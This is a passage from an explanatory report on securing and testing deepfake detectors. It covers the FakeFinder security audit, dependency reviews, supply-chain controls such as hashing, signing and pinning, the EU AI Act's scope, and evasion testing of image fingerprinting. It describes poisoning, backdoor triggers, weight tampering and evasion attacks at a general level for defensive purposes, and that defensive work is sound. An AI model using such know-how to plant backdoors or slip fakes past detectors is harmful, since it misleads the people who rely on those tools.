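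The attacker would have full control inside the API server's container, including access to the cloud credentials that FakeFinder used to store videos. Brennen and Ashley write that the attacker could then, for example, view other users' files, start unauthorised servers and alter the container images, but they do not report doing any of this themselves.

The second way in was a debug console, a page where developers can inspect a running program and give it commands. Brennen and Ashley report that this time the auditors went further and used the console to reach the models and their weights.

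Somebody would notice a clumsy attack through the upload flaw because it would stop FakeFinder from working, but a more careful attack could be hard to detect. The auditors' early tests suggested that monitoring traffic in and out of the system might not be enough, because much of the activity would be between services in the same cloud account.

### From a software flaw to the training data

Stealing FakeFinder's weights would have gained an attacker little, because the six models were already public and five had been trained on videos of paid actors, whose participation was publicly known. The same flaw in a company's private detector would be more serious. An intruder who copied the weights could query the model offline without limit and see unrounded scores, which would defeat two of the simpler defences against membership inference. The intruder could also use attacks that need white-box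 access, such as LeakBoost, or adjust a fake in private until it passed.

Membership inference might not even be necessary if the server's cloud credentials also gave access to the company's training footage.

An intruder who could write to the shared drive could install backdoored weights, but altering the API server's code to return a low score for certain videos would be easier because it requires no training. Reinstalling the server from a clean copy would remove the code change but leave backdoored weights on the drive.

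Using six models gives some protection if only one of them has a backdoor. If the collective score is a simple average and all six models score a fake at 0.9, a backdoor that lowers one score to 0.1 reduces the average only to about 0.77. The user can also see that one model disagrees with the rest. But an intruder who controls the API server or the shared drive could change all six scores.

### Ninety-three packages

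IQT's *Open Source Software Nutrition Labels* describes a closer look at the packages that the six models depended on. The team combined the models' requirements files, which list the packages to install, and counted 93 direct dependencies. It then built a sortable table inspired by the nutrition labels on food. For each package, the "label" showed:

- a health score from 0 to 100, which the security company Snyk calculates from community and security data
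- the licence and how the package's maintenance was funded
- the number of people who had contributed code, and the number who could publish new versions
- the number of past releases and the days since the latest one
- the number of other packages it depended on

These figures can help a team decide which packages to examine first. A package with no release in three years may not get a quick fix when somebody finds a flaw. Other figures, such as the number of people who can publish new versions, are harder to interpret. If only one person can, the package may be abandoned when that person loses interest, but if ten people can, an attacker has ten accounts to try to steal.

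The label showed no serious security concerns, though a few packages scored low enough to deserve another look. FakeFinder's developers found the information useful. But a good score would not have protected them from a hijacked release, since the attackers who compromised LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning chose popular packages.

The study left out indirect dependencies, the further packages that those 93 needed. IQT does not explain why, but it was working from requirements files, which often name only the packages that a program uses directly. The label showed how many indirect dependencies each package had but did not assess them. IQT recommends including them in a more thorough review. The torchtriton attack is a good reason to do so, because the malicious package reached people who had only chosen to install PyTorch.

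One model, WM, accounted for 71 of the 93 packages. It had come second in Facebook's competition, but IQT questioned whether it was worth the extra exposure unless someone could show that it offered a unique benefit. Running FakeFinder on the same videos with and without WM could show whether it catches a kind of fake that the other five models miss. IQT does not report such a comparison.

Removing WM might also eliminate fewer than 71 packages, since other models could need some of them. Developers sometimes create a requirements file by exporting every package installed on their computer, including ones the program doesn't use. If WM's developers did this, the team might be able to shorten the list and keep the model.

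Removing WM would not have fixed the upload flaw, because that flaw was in the API server, which IQT Labs had written itself. The 93 packages were only those the six models required.

### A detector of face swaps

The auditors also found a weakness that a forger could exploit without breaking into the system. They believed that every fake in the competition's training data was a face swap, and that Facebook had not told the competitors this. Facebook's test data included other manipulations, such as videos with an altered frame rate. Neither FakeFinder's documentation nor its interface described the limits of the training data.

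A user might therefore submit a video with only the lip movements altered, get a low score and conclude that it was genuine. In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Brennen states the face-swap finding as a fact instead of a belief, and adds that many models from the competition failed to detect other kinds of deepfake. Brennen gives no figures, but Cao and Gong's classifiers were similarly poor at catching fakes made with unfamiliar methods.

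Such failures may be more common than attacks. IQT Labs and the law firm BNH.AI collected 169 AI system failures reported in the news between 1988 and 2021, and 95% of them were unintentional. News reports probably miss many attacks, though.

The audit also found signs of bias. Brennen and Ashley report that one of the two models tested wrongly flagged videos with East Asian faces 6.4 times as often as videos with White faces. However, the ratios published in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?* (Hall and Burt, 2022) imply rates of only about 3.2% and 0.5%, probably based on a handful of errors.

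### What the auditors recommended

Most of the security recommendations were ordinary software practice. The table lists the main ones and the problems that would remain if the developers adopted each one alone.

| Recommendation | What it would help prevent | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the faulty upload code | Outsiders replacing FakeFinder's code through an upload | Attacks through other flaws, such as one in the video decoder |
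| Turn off debug mode before publishing code | Access through the console, and automatic reloading of altered code | Saving a file in the wrong place |
| Make drives read-only where possible | Changes to the weights from a model server | Copying the weights, or changing them from an account that installs updates |
| Automate the set-up | Users granting overly broad permissions by mistake | An error in the automated set-up, which every installation would share |
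| Encrypt traffic between servers and verify their identities | Someone intercepting or changing videos and scores on the way | Attacks by an intruder who already controls one of the servers |

The auditors also wanted the interface to explain more clearly what FakeFinder could detect. They had imagined its user as an intelligence analyst sorting through videos found online. Brennen and Ashley suggest that any organisation using it should decide in advance how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. The auditors recommended correcting the bias before anyone relied on the tool and testing the four models they had not covered.

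It is unclear whether the developers fixed the security flaws. The auditors wrote in a January 2022 post that they were working with the original team to repair the upload flaw, but no later public statement appears to confirm a fix. The post described the flaw in enough detail for a reader to reproduce it. FakeFinder's code was free to download, so anyone running an older copy would have remained exposed until they installed a fix or wrote their own.

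Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding out why a system failed can take weeks. A plan for a detector might specify who can take the detector offline and who will check urgent videos while it is offline.

### Has anyone audited a detector since?

There appears to be no later public security audit of a deepfake detector. IQT Labs went on to audit RoBERTa, a language model, and SkyScan, which photographs and labels aircraft. The most important flaw found in the RoBERTa audit was again outside the model, in Jupyter, a common tool for running data-science code. Under some conditions, this previously unknown vulnerability let the team view or change files that should have been hidden.

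The FakeFinder audit was also the basis of a training exercise at the US National Defense University, described in *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025). Participants had to decide whether to trust a fictional version of FakeFinder during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. They reported its finding despite doubts about the tool, and in the scenario the finding was wrong.

Other public evaluations of detectors have examined different questions. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of six tools, but not their security. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) presents a benchmark, developed for the human rights organisation WITNESS, that covers matters such as fairness, accessibility and whether a tool can explain its results.

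The security company Trail of Bits audited Gradio 5, a popular package that a detector might use to put a web page in front of its model, and described the work in *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024). The auditors thought that Gradio's users could not be expected to configure its security settings themselves, so they worked with its developers to make the defaults safer. A detector team that used Gradio would benefit from this, but would still have to check its own code.

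The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* is a public website that, like FakeFinder, offers many open-source detectors through one interface. The site carries a warning that these are research prototypes whose results may be inaccurate or inconsistent. Nobody appears to have published a security audit of it.

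## Which supply-chain controls are recommended, and what does each one stop?

Most of the recommended controls help developers check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They work well against malicious packages and swapped detector weights, but much less well against a poisoned dataset or a backdoored network from an honest publisher, and they do almost nothing to stop membership inference. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the design of models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

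Two other official documents describe the controls in more detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It deals mainly with training data. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers the whole life of an AI system.

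### Training data

NSA advises dataset publishers to provide a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file, for every item. People who download the data should check each item against its hash and discard any that doesn't match. Changing even one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and with modern methods there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

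Hashes matter most for datasets that are only lists of links. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses, which is called *split-view poisoning*. The NSA estimates that an attacker could often control enough of such a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images. A detector team that took its genuine pictures from a list with hashes would notice the swap. It might also have to discard many harmless pictures, because a website that recompresses its images changes their hashes too.

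For a collection such as FaceForensics++, the hashes must come from the original team, because anyone who uploads an altered copy can also publish hashes that match it. Hashes also don't help if the data were already poisoned when the publisher calculated them. NSA describes how attackers could edit Wikipedia just before it saves a public copy, and cites an estimate that they could poison up to 6.5% of it. An attacker could similarly post deepfakes labelled as interviews before a detector team starts collecting clips. NSA concedes that curators have trouble with edits that look valid to people but affect a machine, such as hidden watermarks. Many of the triggers in the experiments on face detectors fit that description.

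Records of where the data came from make the damage from poisoning easier to repair, though they don't prevent it. ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends noting at least the source and the time of download. Its reasoning is that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If someone later reports that a YouTube channel posted fakes as genuine interviews, the team can use the records to find the clips it took from that channel and the versions of the detector that were trained on them. NIST also mentions *poison forensics*, which traces an attack on the finished model back to the training examples responsible.

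The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed database where users can add entries but can't alter old ones. A permanently cropped or resized image becomes a new entry. A detector team would therefore need entries for the face crops its classifier learns from, as well as for its videos. The team should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

Information attached to media files could help check whether they are correctly labeled as real or fake. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how *content credentials*, signed records of a file's origin and edits, can also reveal tampering with datasets and models. A credential from a camera would be some evidence that a video is genuine. But NSA notes that credentials alone can't establish whether content is true, and the clips in FaceForensics++ predate the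 C2PA standard, so they were recorded without them.

Some of NSA's other suggestions suit deepfake data less well. It recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. That should help against random false labels but, like fine-tuning on clean faces, should do little to weaken a backdoor. For data from the web, NSA suggests, for example, trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, but a popular deepfake can easily meet that test. NSA also wants providers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but an honest provider could do so without realising that someone had poisoned the data.

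Another suggestion is to combine several models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. This won't help if they are all trained on the same copy of FaceForensics++. NIST lists methods that divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and take a majority vote, which provably limits the attacker's influence. Small datasets make this difficult. If an attacker had altered 72 of the 720 genuine training clips, each altered clip could end up in a different part. The team would then need at least 145 parts for the unaffected models to be in the majority, and each model would be trained on about five genuine clips.

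### Downloaded models

If an organisation uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model, ETSI requires it to justify that use in writing, assess the risk and share the justification with users. ETSI also requires organisations to repeat the evaluation of any released model they intend to use. Repeating an ordinary accuracy test can expose an exaggerated claim, but not a backdoor.

A download site's own checks are weaker evidence of safety than many people think. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, researchers uploaded malicious test files to Hugging Face with the site's permission. The site labeled two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format, and it labeled some harmless models "Unsafe". In the paper's survey, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a site with such scanners. By April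 2025, Protect AI, one of the scanning companies, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, though that count may include false alarms.

Weights files that can't run code remove one of the easiest routes for an attacker, but a "safe" setting is not enough. The same team found six flaws that let a model file run code in Keras and Skops, two tools whose newer formats describe a model in JSON, a text format, instead of pickle. Four of the flaws came from how the loading program turned the text back into working code. In another, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for its older HDF5 files without warning, which the developers fixed in version 3.11.3. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary.

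A better option is a weights-only file, such as one in the Safetensors format, with network code the team has written or reviewed itself. The review may also reveal what NIST calls an *architectural backdoor*, where the attacker changes the network's structure. Neither this review nor an ordinary scan will find a backdoor in the weights, so NIST also suggests treating models as untrusted components and limiting the harm their outputs can do. For a detector, that could mean having a person check important videos regardless of the score.

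### Pinned packages and bills of materials

A team *pins* a dependency by recording its exact version and hash, so that the installer refuses anything else. Indirect dependencies should be pinned too. The malicious torchtriton package had the same name as the real one but different contents, so a recorded hash of the real package would have blocked it. Pinning probably also protected the LiteLLM users who kept an older version during the attack.

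The team still has to update eventually. One option is to wait a week before installing a new release, unless it fixes a serious flaw. The malicious releases of all five packages described earlier were available for less than a week, so this delay would have avoided them. The delay works only because other people install new releases sooner and report problems. An attacker could defeat it with code that stays inactive for more than a week.

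A vulnerability scanner compares the installed versions with a database of known vulnerabilities. It would flag a detector that still used PyTorch 2.5.1, but it couldn't detect a malicious release that nobody had reported yet. ETSI requires "secure software supply chain processes" without prescribing pinning or a particular kind of scan.

To know what to scan, a team needs a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the software, models and datasets in the detector. ETSI requires an inventory that shows how these components depend on one another, but doesn't specify a format. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe models and datasets as well as software. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), CycloneDX is standardized as ECMA-424.

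When news of the PyTorch Lightning attack came out, a team with an up-to-date bill of materials could have checked in minutes whether any of its detectors used a malicious version, instead of searching every container image. But a bill of materials doesn't show whether a component is safe. Each entry also needs a hash and a download address, because a name like "FaceForensics++" doesn't identify which copy the team used.

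Publishing the whole list reveals the names of the detector's training datasets. These tell a forger which deepfake methods the detector learned from, and help an attacker build shadow models for membership inference. A company could publish the software list and give the data list only to customers and auditors. Researchers who want others to reproduce their results have good reason to publish both.

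### What a signed model proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models. The publisher's program hashes every file in a release, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Publishers can also use Sigstore, which lets them sign through an existing online account instead of keeping a long-term key.

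Suppose that a university team downloads ready-cropped FaceForensics++ faces from someone else's page. Whoever made the copy has put a faint trigger on 5% of the faces and labelled them real. The team trains a detector, gets the accuracy it expected, and publishes the weights with a signature. A company then checks the download:

1. The hash of every file matches the signed list, so nobody has changed the files since the university signed them.
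2. The university's public key confirms the signature, so whoever signed the list had the university's private key.
3. The university is the publisher the company meant to use, not someone with a similar name.

Every check succeeds, and the company installs a detector that will accept any fake with the trigger. The university signed the file it had made, and nobody on the team knew about the backdoor.

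The signature would stop someone who broke into the download page and replaced the weights, unless that person had also stolen the university's key. If somebody later discovered the poisoning, the company could also use the signature to confirm whether it had the affected version. The company has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept. The people who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have put a valid signature on their own files.

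A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses files outside the signed part of a release, such as templates and supporting code. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this. In a detector, the unsigned files might include the threshold for flagging a fake. An attacker who raised it from 0.5 to 0.95 would get many more fakes accepted without changing the weights.

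A signature also stops matching when the weights change. If the company fine-tunes the university's detector, it has to sign the result itself, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out for models in general. Customers can then verify the company's file, but they can't trace it to the university's version unless the company also publishes a record linking the two.

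Developers are trying to extend signatures to cover more of a model's history. *Sentry* (2025) applies them to datasets as well as models, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, aims for tamper-proof records of how a model was made. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still described adding information about training data to OMS signatures as future work. Even with that information, the customer would have to rely on the publisher's claims about the data. In the example, the university would sign, in good faith, a statement that it had trained on FaceForensics++.

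### Builds

An *isolated build* assembles the detector's software on a temporary machine that can download only approved packages and holds no sensitive passwords. A malicious package can still tamper with the software during the build, but it can't easily reach the team's other systems. SLSA, a framework for software supply-chain security, sorts build processes into levels. Level 1 requires a record of how the team built the software, level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record, and level 3 adds stronger protection against tampering during the build.

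A signed build record would have exposed the two malicious Ultralytics releases that the attacker uploaded directly, but perhaps not the two that came from the project's own build system. A *reproducible build*, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical package, should catch all four. An independent builder can compare their own package with the released one and find the added code.

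Training a classifier is much harder to reproduce. The program shuffles the examples at random, and small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers can grow during training, so two runs usually give different weights even without tampering. NIST says this makes it harder to check whether an attacker has altered the training code. Fixing the random choices can help, but NIST cites an attack that hides in them by manipulating dropout. Repeating the training exactly on poisoned data would also reproduce the backdoor.

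### Storage and recovery

Under *least privilege*, each account can do only what its job requires. The server that runs the detector needs to read the weights but not to change them. A separate account can install updates, and the server can check the signature whenever it loads the file. FakeFinder's auditors recommended read-only drives for the same reason, although an intruder could still copy the weights.

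ETSI also requires developers to keep non-public training data in the development and training environments, so that a break-in at the public web server is less likely to expose customers' footage. An attacker who can't get the weights can still try to build a similar model by submitting many files and training on the detector's answers. ETSI recommends limiting how fast customers can send queries, but NIST warns that determined attackers can get around such measures.

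If an attack succeeds, the team needs a clean version to return to. ETSI requires a tested recovery plan and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For a detector, that state includes the weights, face extractor, packages, threshold and settings. The team should practise restoring it on a spare server and check that a fixed set of videos gets the same scores as before.

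Restoring last month's version of the detector undoes the damage if an intruder replaced the weights last week. It may not remove a backdoor that came from a bad dataset the team downloaded two years ago, because every version since then may contain it. The older version may also have software flaws that the team has since fixed. Restoring it doesn't correct decisions people have already made, so the team also needs logs that show which videos to check again.

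NSA says that a sudden change in performance is more likely to come from an attack, and a gradual one from ordinary changes in the incoming data. This distinction may help detect crude attacks, but Yuan and colleagues' backdoors hardly changed a detector's ordinary accuracy. A team that waited for a sudden drop would probably never restore a detector with such a backdoor.

### Controls against attacks

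ETSI lists membership inference among the threats developers should consider, but the table shows that supply-chain controls hardly affect it. Developers have to rely on the privacy defences described earlier.

| Control | Poisoned dataset | Backdoored pretrained model | Malicious package | Altered weights in storage | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset hashes and records of origin | Stops later changes and helps with clean-up | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
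| Trusted model sources | No effect | Lowers the risk | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Weights-only files | No effect | Blocks code in the file but keeps the backdoor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Pinned and scanned packages | No effect | No effect | Stops unexpected versions and finds known flaws | No effect | No effect |
| Bill of materials | Helps find affected detectors | Helps find affected detectors | Helps find affected detectors | No effect | May help the attacker if public |
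| Signed models | No effect | Stops a swapped file but not the publisher's own mistake | No effect | Reveals the change if the server checks | No effect |
| Isolated and reproducible builds | No effect | No effect | Limits theft and reveals code added during the build | No effect | No effect |
| Read-only storage and least privilege | Protects the stored copy | No effect | Limits the damage | Stops most intruders | Makes direct theft of the data harder |
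| Tested rollback | Works only if a clean version exists | Works only if a clean version exists | Restores the software but not stolen passwords | Restores the weights | No effect |

### Advice and law

The NIST and NSA documents are advice, and NIST describes its own as voluntary. ETSI's standard uses "shall" for its requirements, but a company is bound by them only if something else, such as a contract, requires it to comply. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption makes it a national standard, not a law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

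The EU AI Act is binding, but its robustness and cybersecurity duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Article 15 requires their developers to take appropriate measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't prescribe signatures, pinning or any other specific control.

Whether a detector is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, which would probably include a detector that checks a video for an investigation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal named deepfake detection by police, but the final text doesn't. A detector that a newsroom uses, or one that screens uploads to a social network, is probably not high-risk. The Act also exempts systems that developers create only for scientific research and systems that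 organisations use only for national security, such as the intelligence work that FakeFinder's auditors had in mind.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. After that, most of the duties will fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the detector and puts it on the market. ETSI notes that an organisation can also become a provider by changing a system it uses. A police force that fine-tunes a downloaded detector may therefore take on the developer's duties.

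### Adoption and cost

Model signing is new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the OMS tools in April 2025. NVIDIA now signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard. But a signature protects only users who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that organisations running models still have to set up the checks by hand.

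Developers also seem slow to install security fixes. The researchers who found the flaws in Keras report that after version 3.9.0 was released with important fixes, several versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer ones. They say this suggests that many users keep relying on old versions, but isn't rigorous proof.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these controls reduces attacks on deepfake detectors. Past attacks on packages are the best evidence, and they support pinning much more than they support signed models. For example, a valid signature on PyTorch's weights would not have stopped the torchtriton attack.

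Small research teams can reasonably say they can't do all this. NSA wrote its guide mainly for organisations such as federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and recommends certified storage devices and quantum-resistant signatures. It also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly, which would rule out a lot of deepfake research. ETSI says its standard isn't designed for academic systems that won't be deployed. But researchers publish detectors for other people to use, and FakeFinder's developers built their whole system from such models.

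Some of the controls take little time. A program can hash the 5,000 videos in the original FaceForensics++ in an afternoon, and a team can pin its packages or save its weights in a safer format even faster. Isolated builds, independent security testers and a signed database need money and staff, so it makes sense to leave them to the company that deploys the detector. But only the researchers can record where their training clips came from, and they have to do it while collecting them, because the company can't work it out afterwards.

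## How should a detector be tested before anyone relies on it?

A detector needs several separate tests, because a good result on one kind of input is weak evidence about any other. A detector that classifies every test video correctly can still contain a backdoor, leak its training data or let an intruder run code. Public evaluation schemes now include unfamiliar fakes and sometimes deliberate evasion. Their published descriptions don't mention tests for poisoning, membership leakage or supply-chain compromise, so a buyer has to ask about those separately.

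### What 300 correct verdicts prove

Suppose a tester submits 300 fakes and the detector catches them all. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A detector that misses 1% of fakes of the kind tested has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 in a test. If a detector catches all 300, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate on such fakes is below about 1%. With no misses in n fakes, the limit is about 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 fakes with no misses. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

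The trials have to be independent. If the 300 fakes are 30 frames from each of ten videos, they may count as little more than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure only put the miss rate below 26%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of fake tested. If all 300 were sharp face swaps, the tester has learned nothing about altered lip movements in a clip from a messaging app. A perfect score is no evidence about a backdoor if none of the fakes carried its trigger. A poisoned detector that misses 0.1% of ordinary fakes and every fake with the trigger has a 74% chance of catching 300 ordinary fakes in a row, the same as a clean detector that misses 0.1% of ordinary fakes. If all 300 carried one particular trigger, a perfect score would rule out only that trigger.

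Testers should run separate trials on genuine videos. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 genuine videos, its false positive rate is probably below 1%, but a platform that screens a million genuine videos a day could still get up to 10,000 false alarms daily.

### A test programme

| Test | What the tester does | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Submits genuine and fake videos collected separately from the training data | Low error rates on media of that kind | Other media, and any attack |
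| Unfamiliar fakes | Uses deepfake methods absent from the training data | The detector doesn't rely only on traces of methods it has learned | Methods nobody included |
| Compression | Sends the same clips through the apps and websites that customers use | Verdicts survive those changes | Other edits, such as screenshots |
| Evasion | Attacks the detector with several levels of access | The attacks tried rarely work | Better attacks |
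| Membership inference | Compares people in the training data with similar people left out of it | Known attacks identify few members | Stronger attacks |
| Backdoor search | Examines the data, tries known triggers and searches for others | No sign of the kinds of trigger the search can find | Other triggers, such as ones that need a passcode |
| Whole service | Tries to break in through uploads, accounts, packages and servers | The routes tried are closed | Flaws the testers missed or later updates introduce |

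For the compression test, the tester should submit each clip before and after processing. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the compressed clips were harder to classify to begin with. Even small changes can alter a detector's verdict. anlen and Wojciak describe a public detector that correctly labelled an AI-generated image as fake, then called it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution.

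The tester also has to decide how to count files that get no verdict. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a rule called "failure is suspicious" in its tests of software that checks identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. If the software crashes, DHS counts a forged document as detected and a genuine one as falsely rejected. A similar rule would suit a deepfake detector whose face extractor finds no face, but only if the customer treats such videos as suspicious. If the customer lets these videos pass as real, the test should count them as real.

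A useless detector can still score well. In a 2025 contest on fair deepfake detection, teams could get a perfect fairness score by calling every image fake, as AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?* reports. Testers should therefore always report the miss rate and the false positive rate together, at the threshold the buyer will use. AUC helps compare detectors, but it doesn't measure how many genuine clips a newsroom will wrongly reject.

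A membership-inference test works best if the developers plan it before training. They can exclude a random group of people in their dataset from training, then measure how often an attack identifies the people they trained on, at a low false positive rate. This requires data from more people than many companies have. With 1,000 people left out, a false positive rate of 0.1% is one person, so the result would depend heavily on that person's face.

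The backdoor search should itself be tested, because the standard methods have worked so badly on face detectors. A team could train a spare copy of its detector on data it has deliberately poisoned, then ask colleagues who don't know the trigger to look for it. If they miss it, the team shouldn't be reassured when the same search finds nothing in the real detector. If they find it, the search works on at least that kind of trigger.

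The FakeFinder audit is a reasonable starting point for testing the whole service, though the auditors had no time to test the video decoder with malformed files. Testing for any service that accepts videos from strangers should include that step.

### Attackers with different levels of access

A single figure for "robustness" can hide a lot, because an attacker who has the detector's code can do much more than one who can only edit a picture. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, show how to test these attackers separately. The two University of Edinburgh researchers studied *fingerprinting*, which uses faint patterns in an AI-generated image to work out which generator made it. They tested 14 fingerprinting methods on faces from 12 generators, and considered three attackers:

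- One can read the whole fingerprinting system and calculate which small pixel changes will alter its answer.
- Another can't see the system but knows which 12 generators it chooses between. This attacker collects images from each, trains a substitute system and attacks that, hoping that the same changes will fool the real one.
- The last knows nothing about the system and makes one everyday edit, such as slight blurring, light JPEG compression, or shrinking the image by a tenth and enlarging it again.

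A *removal* attack succeeds if the system attributes an image to any wrong generator, while a *forgery* attack succeeds only if the system attributes it to the particular generator the attacker chose, for example to blame another company for a harmful image. Yao and Juarez attacked only images whose generator the system had identified correctly, and kept the changes too small to see.

The table uses the most successful attack of each kind against each fingerprinting method.

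| Attacker | Median removal rate | Methods with removal above 50% | Median forgery rate | Methods with forgery above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the system | 94% | 13 of 14 | 22% | 6 of 14 |
| Knows only the generators | 74% | 9 of 14 | 7% | None |
| Makes everyday edits | 46% | 6 of 14 | Not tested | Not tested |

High accuracy on unaltered images did not protect a method from attack. The most accurate method identified the right generator 98.5% of the time, but the best-informed attacker defeated it on every image. Another method kept removal rates to at most about 2% against attackers without access to the system, but it was only 64% accurate on unaltered images.

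Against one method, the attacker who could read the system succeeded 31% of the time and the less informed attacker 71%. The method's fingerprinting calculation was hard to attack directly, so the researchers trained a rough imitation of it, which apparently worked less well than the less informed attacker's simple substitute. A real attacker with full access could use either, so testers should give a well-informed attacker all the weaker attacks too. They should also consider whether a low success rate only means that their attack was poor.

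Results also varied between training runs of the same method. Light JPEG compression defeated the most accurate method 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 57 points. A spread that wide means the compression hardly ever worked in some runs and nearly always worked in others. A test of one trained detector may therefore not apply to the next version, even if only the random choices in training have changed.

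The rates for the second attacker may be somewhat too high. Yao and Juarez tried each calculated attack at six strengths and counted it as a success if any strength worked. An attacker who can't check the system's answer wouldn't know which of the six images to use.

These rates don't show how often a fake would pass as real, because the systems had to pick one of 12 generators and "real" was not an option. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that an image whose fingerprint now points to the wrong generator may still look synthetic to a deepfake detector. The strongest attacker in the experiment could read the fingerprinting system. TV Technology wrongly describes this attacker as having full access to the image generator.

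The design also works for deepfake detectors if the tester adds a fourth attacker with the same access as a paying customer of an online detector, who can submit files and see the answers but can't inspect the system. None of the original three had this level of access, since the first could inspect everything and the other two saw no answers. The fourth attacker should have the same query limits as any other customer.

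### Why benchmark scores fall in use

NIST's *GenAI*, a description of the agency's 2026 deepfake tests, cites a 45–50% fall in performance when detectors move from academic tests to real use, but doesn't specify the measure. If the figure is a relative drop in accuracy, a detector that was right 96% of the time in academic tests would be right about 50% of the time in real use, no better than guessing.

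Part of the problem is that benchmarks contain easier material than detectors face in practice. Many of the files that journalists send to WITNESS's network of experts have gone through several messaging apps, and some are too degraded for any tool to judge. anlen and Wojciak also cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes found online. Both open-source and commercial detectors did poorly on it. The open-source ones improved considerably after further training on similar fakes, but the improvement may not last once forgers change their methods.

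Benchmarks sometimes contain poor fakes. Stephanie Schuckers, who studies biometric security at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, told a conference that most face swaps in existing benchmark datasets didn't match the person they were meant to imitate. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that her laboratory is now testing face-swapping apps for this reason.

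Different tools also fail in different ways. Rettinger and colleagues had professional investigators try six free tools on authentic, edited and AI-generated images. The three forensic tools, which help a person examine an image for signs of editing, caught most fakes but often led users to reject authentic images. The three AI classifiers recognised most authentic images but missed many fakes. The investigators did substantially better with their own judgment than any of the tools did. But they had law-enforcement experience, and a moderator with thousands of images to check might do worse.

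### What public schemes test

| Scheme | What it covers | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's forensic programme | Old and new fakes, including blurred and compressed ones | Edits meant to hide traces of a fake |
| NIST's 2026 deepfake tests | Realistic synthetic people, face and body swaps | Images altered to fool detectors |
| DHS's RIVR tests | Remote identity checks, with a new track for deepfakes | Fake documents, spoofs and deepfakes |
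| FIDO certification | Face matching and other biometric checks | Spoofs shown to the camera |
| UK evaluation framework | Impersonation, fraud and sexual deepfakes | Not described |
| WITNESS's TRIED benchmark | A checklist on design, testing, fairness and upkeep | Asks whether anyone has tested evasion |

NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a programme for people who examine evidence for courts. NIST wants them to test tools themselves, on material such as low-quality surveillance footage, and is preparing a practice kit with sample media and scoring software. The *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* describes NIST's earlier, narrower pilot, in which some teams generate images and others try to detect them. The *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) limits the task to fully AI-generated images, so a good score would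 be weak evidence that a detector can spot face swaps.

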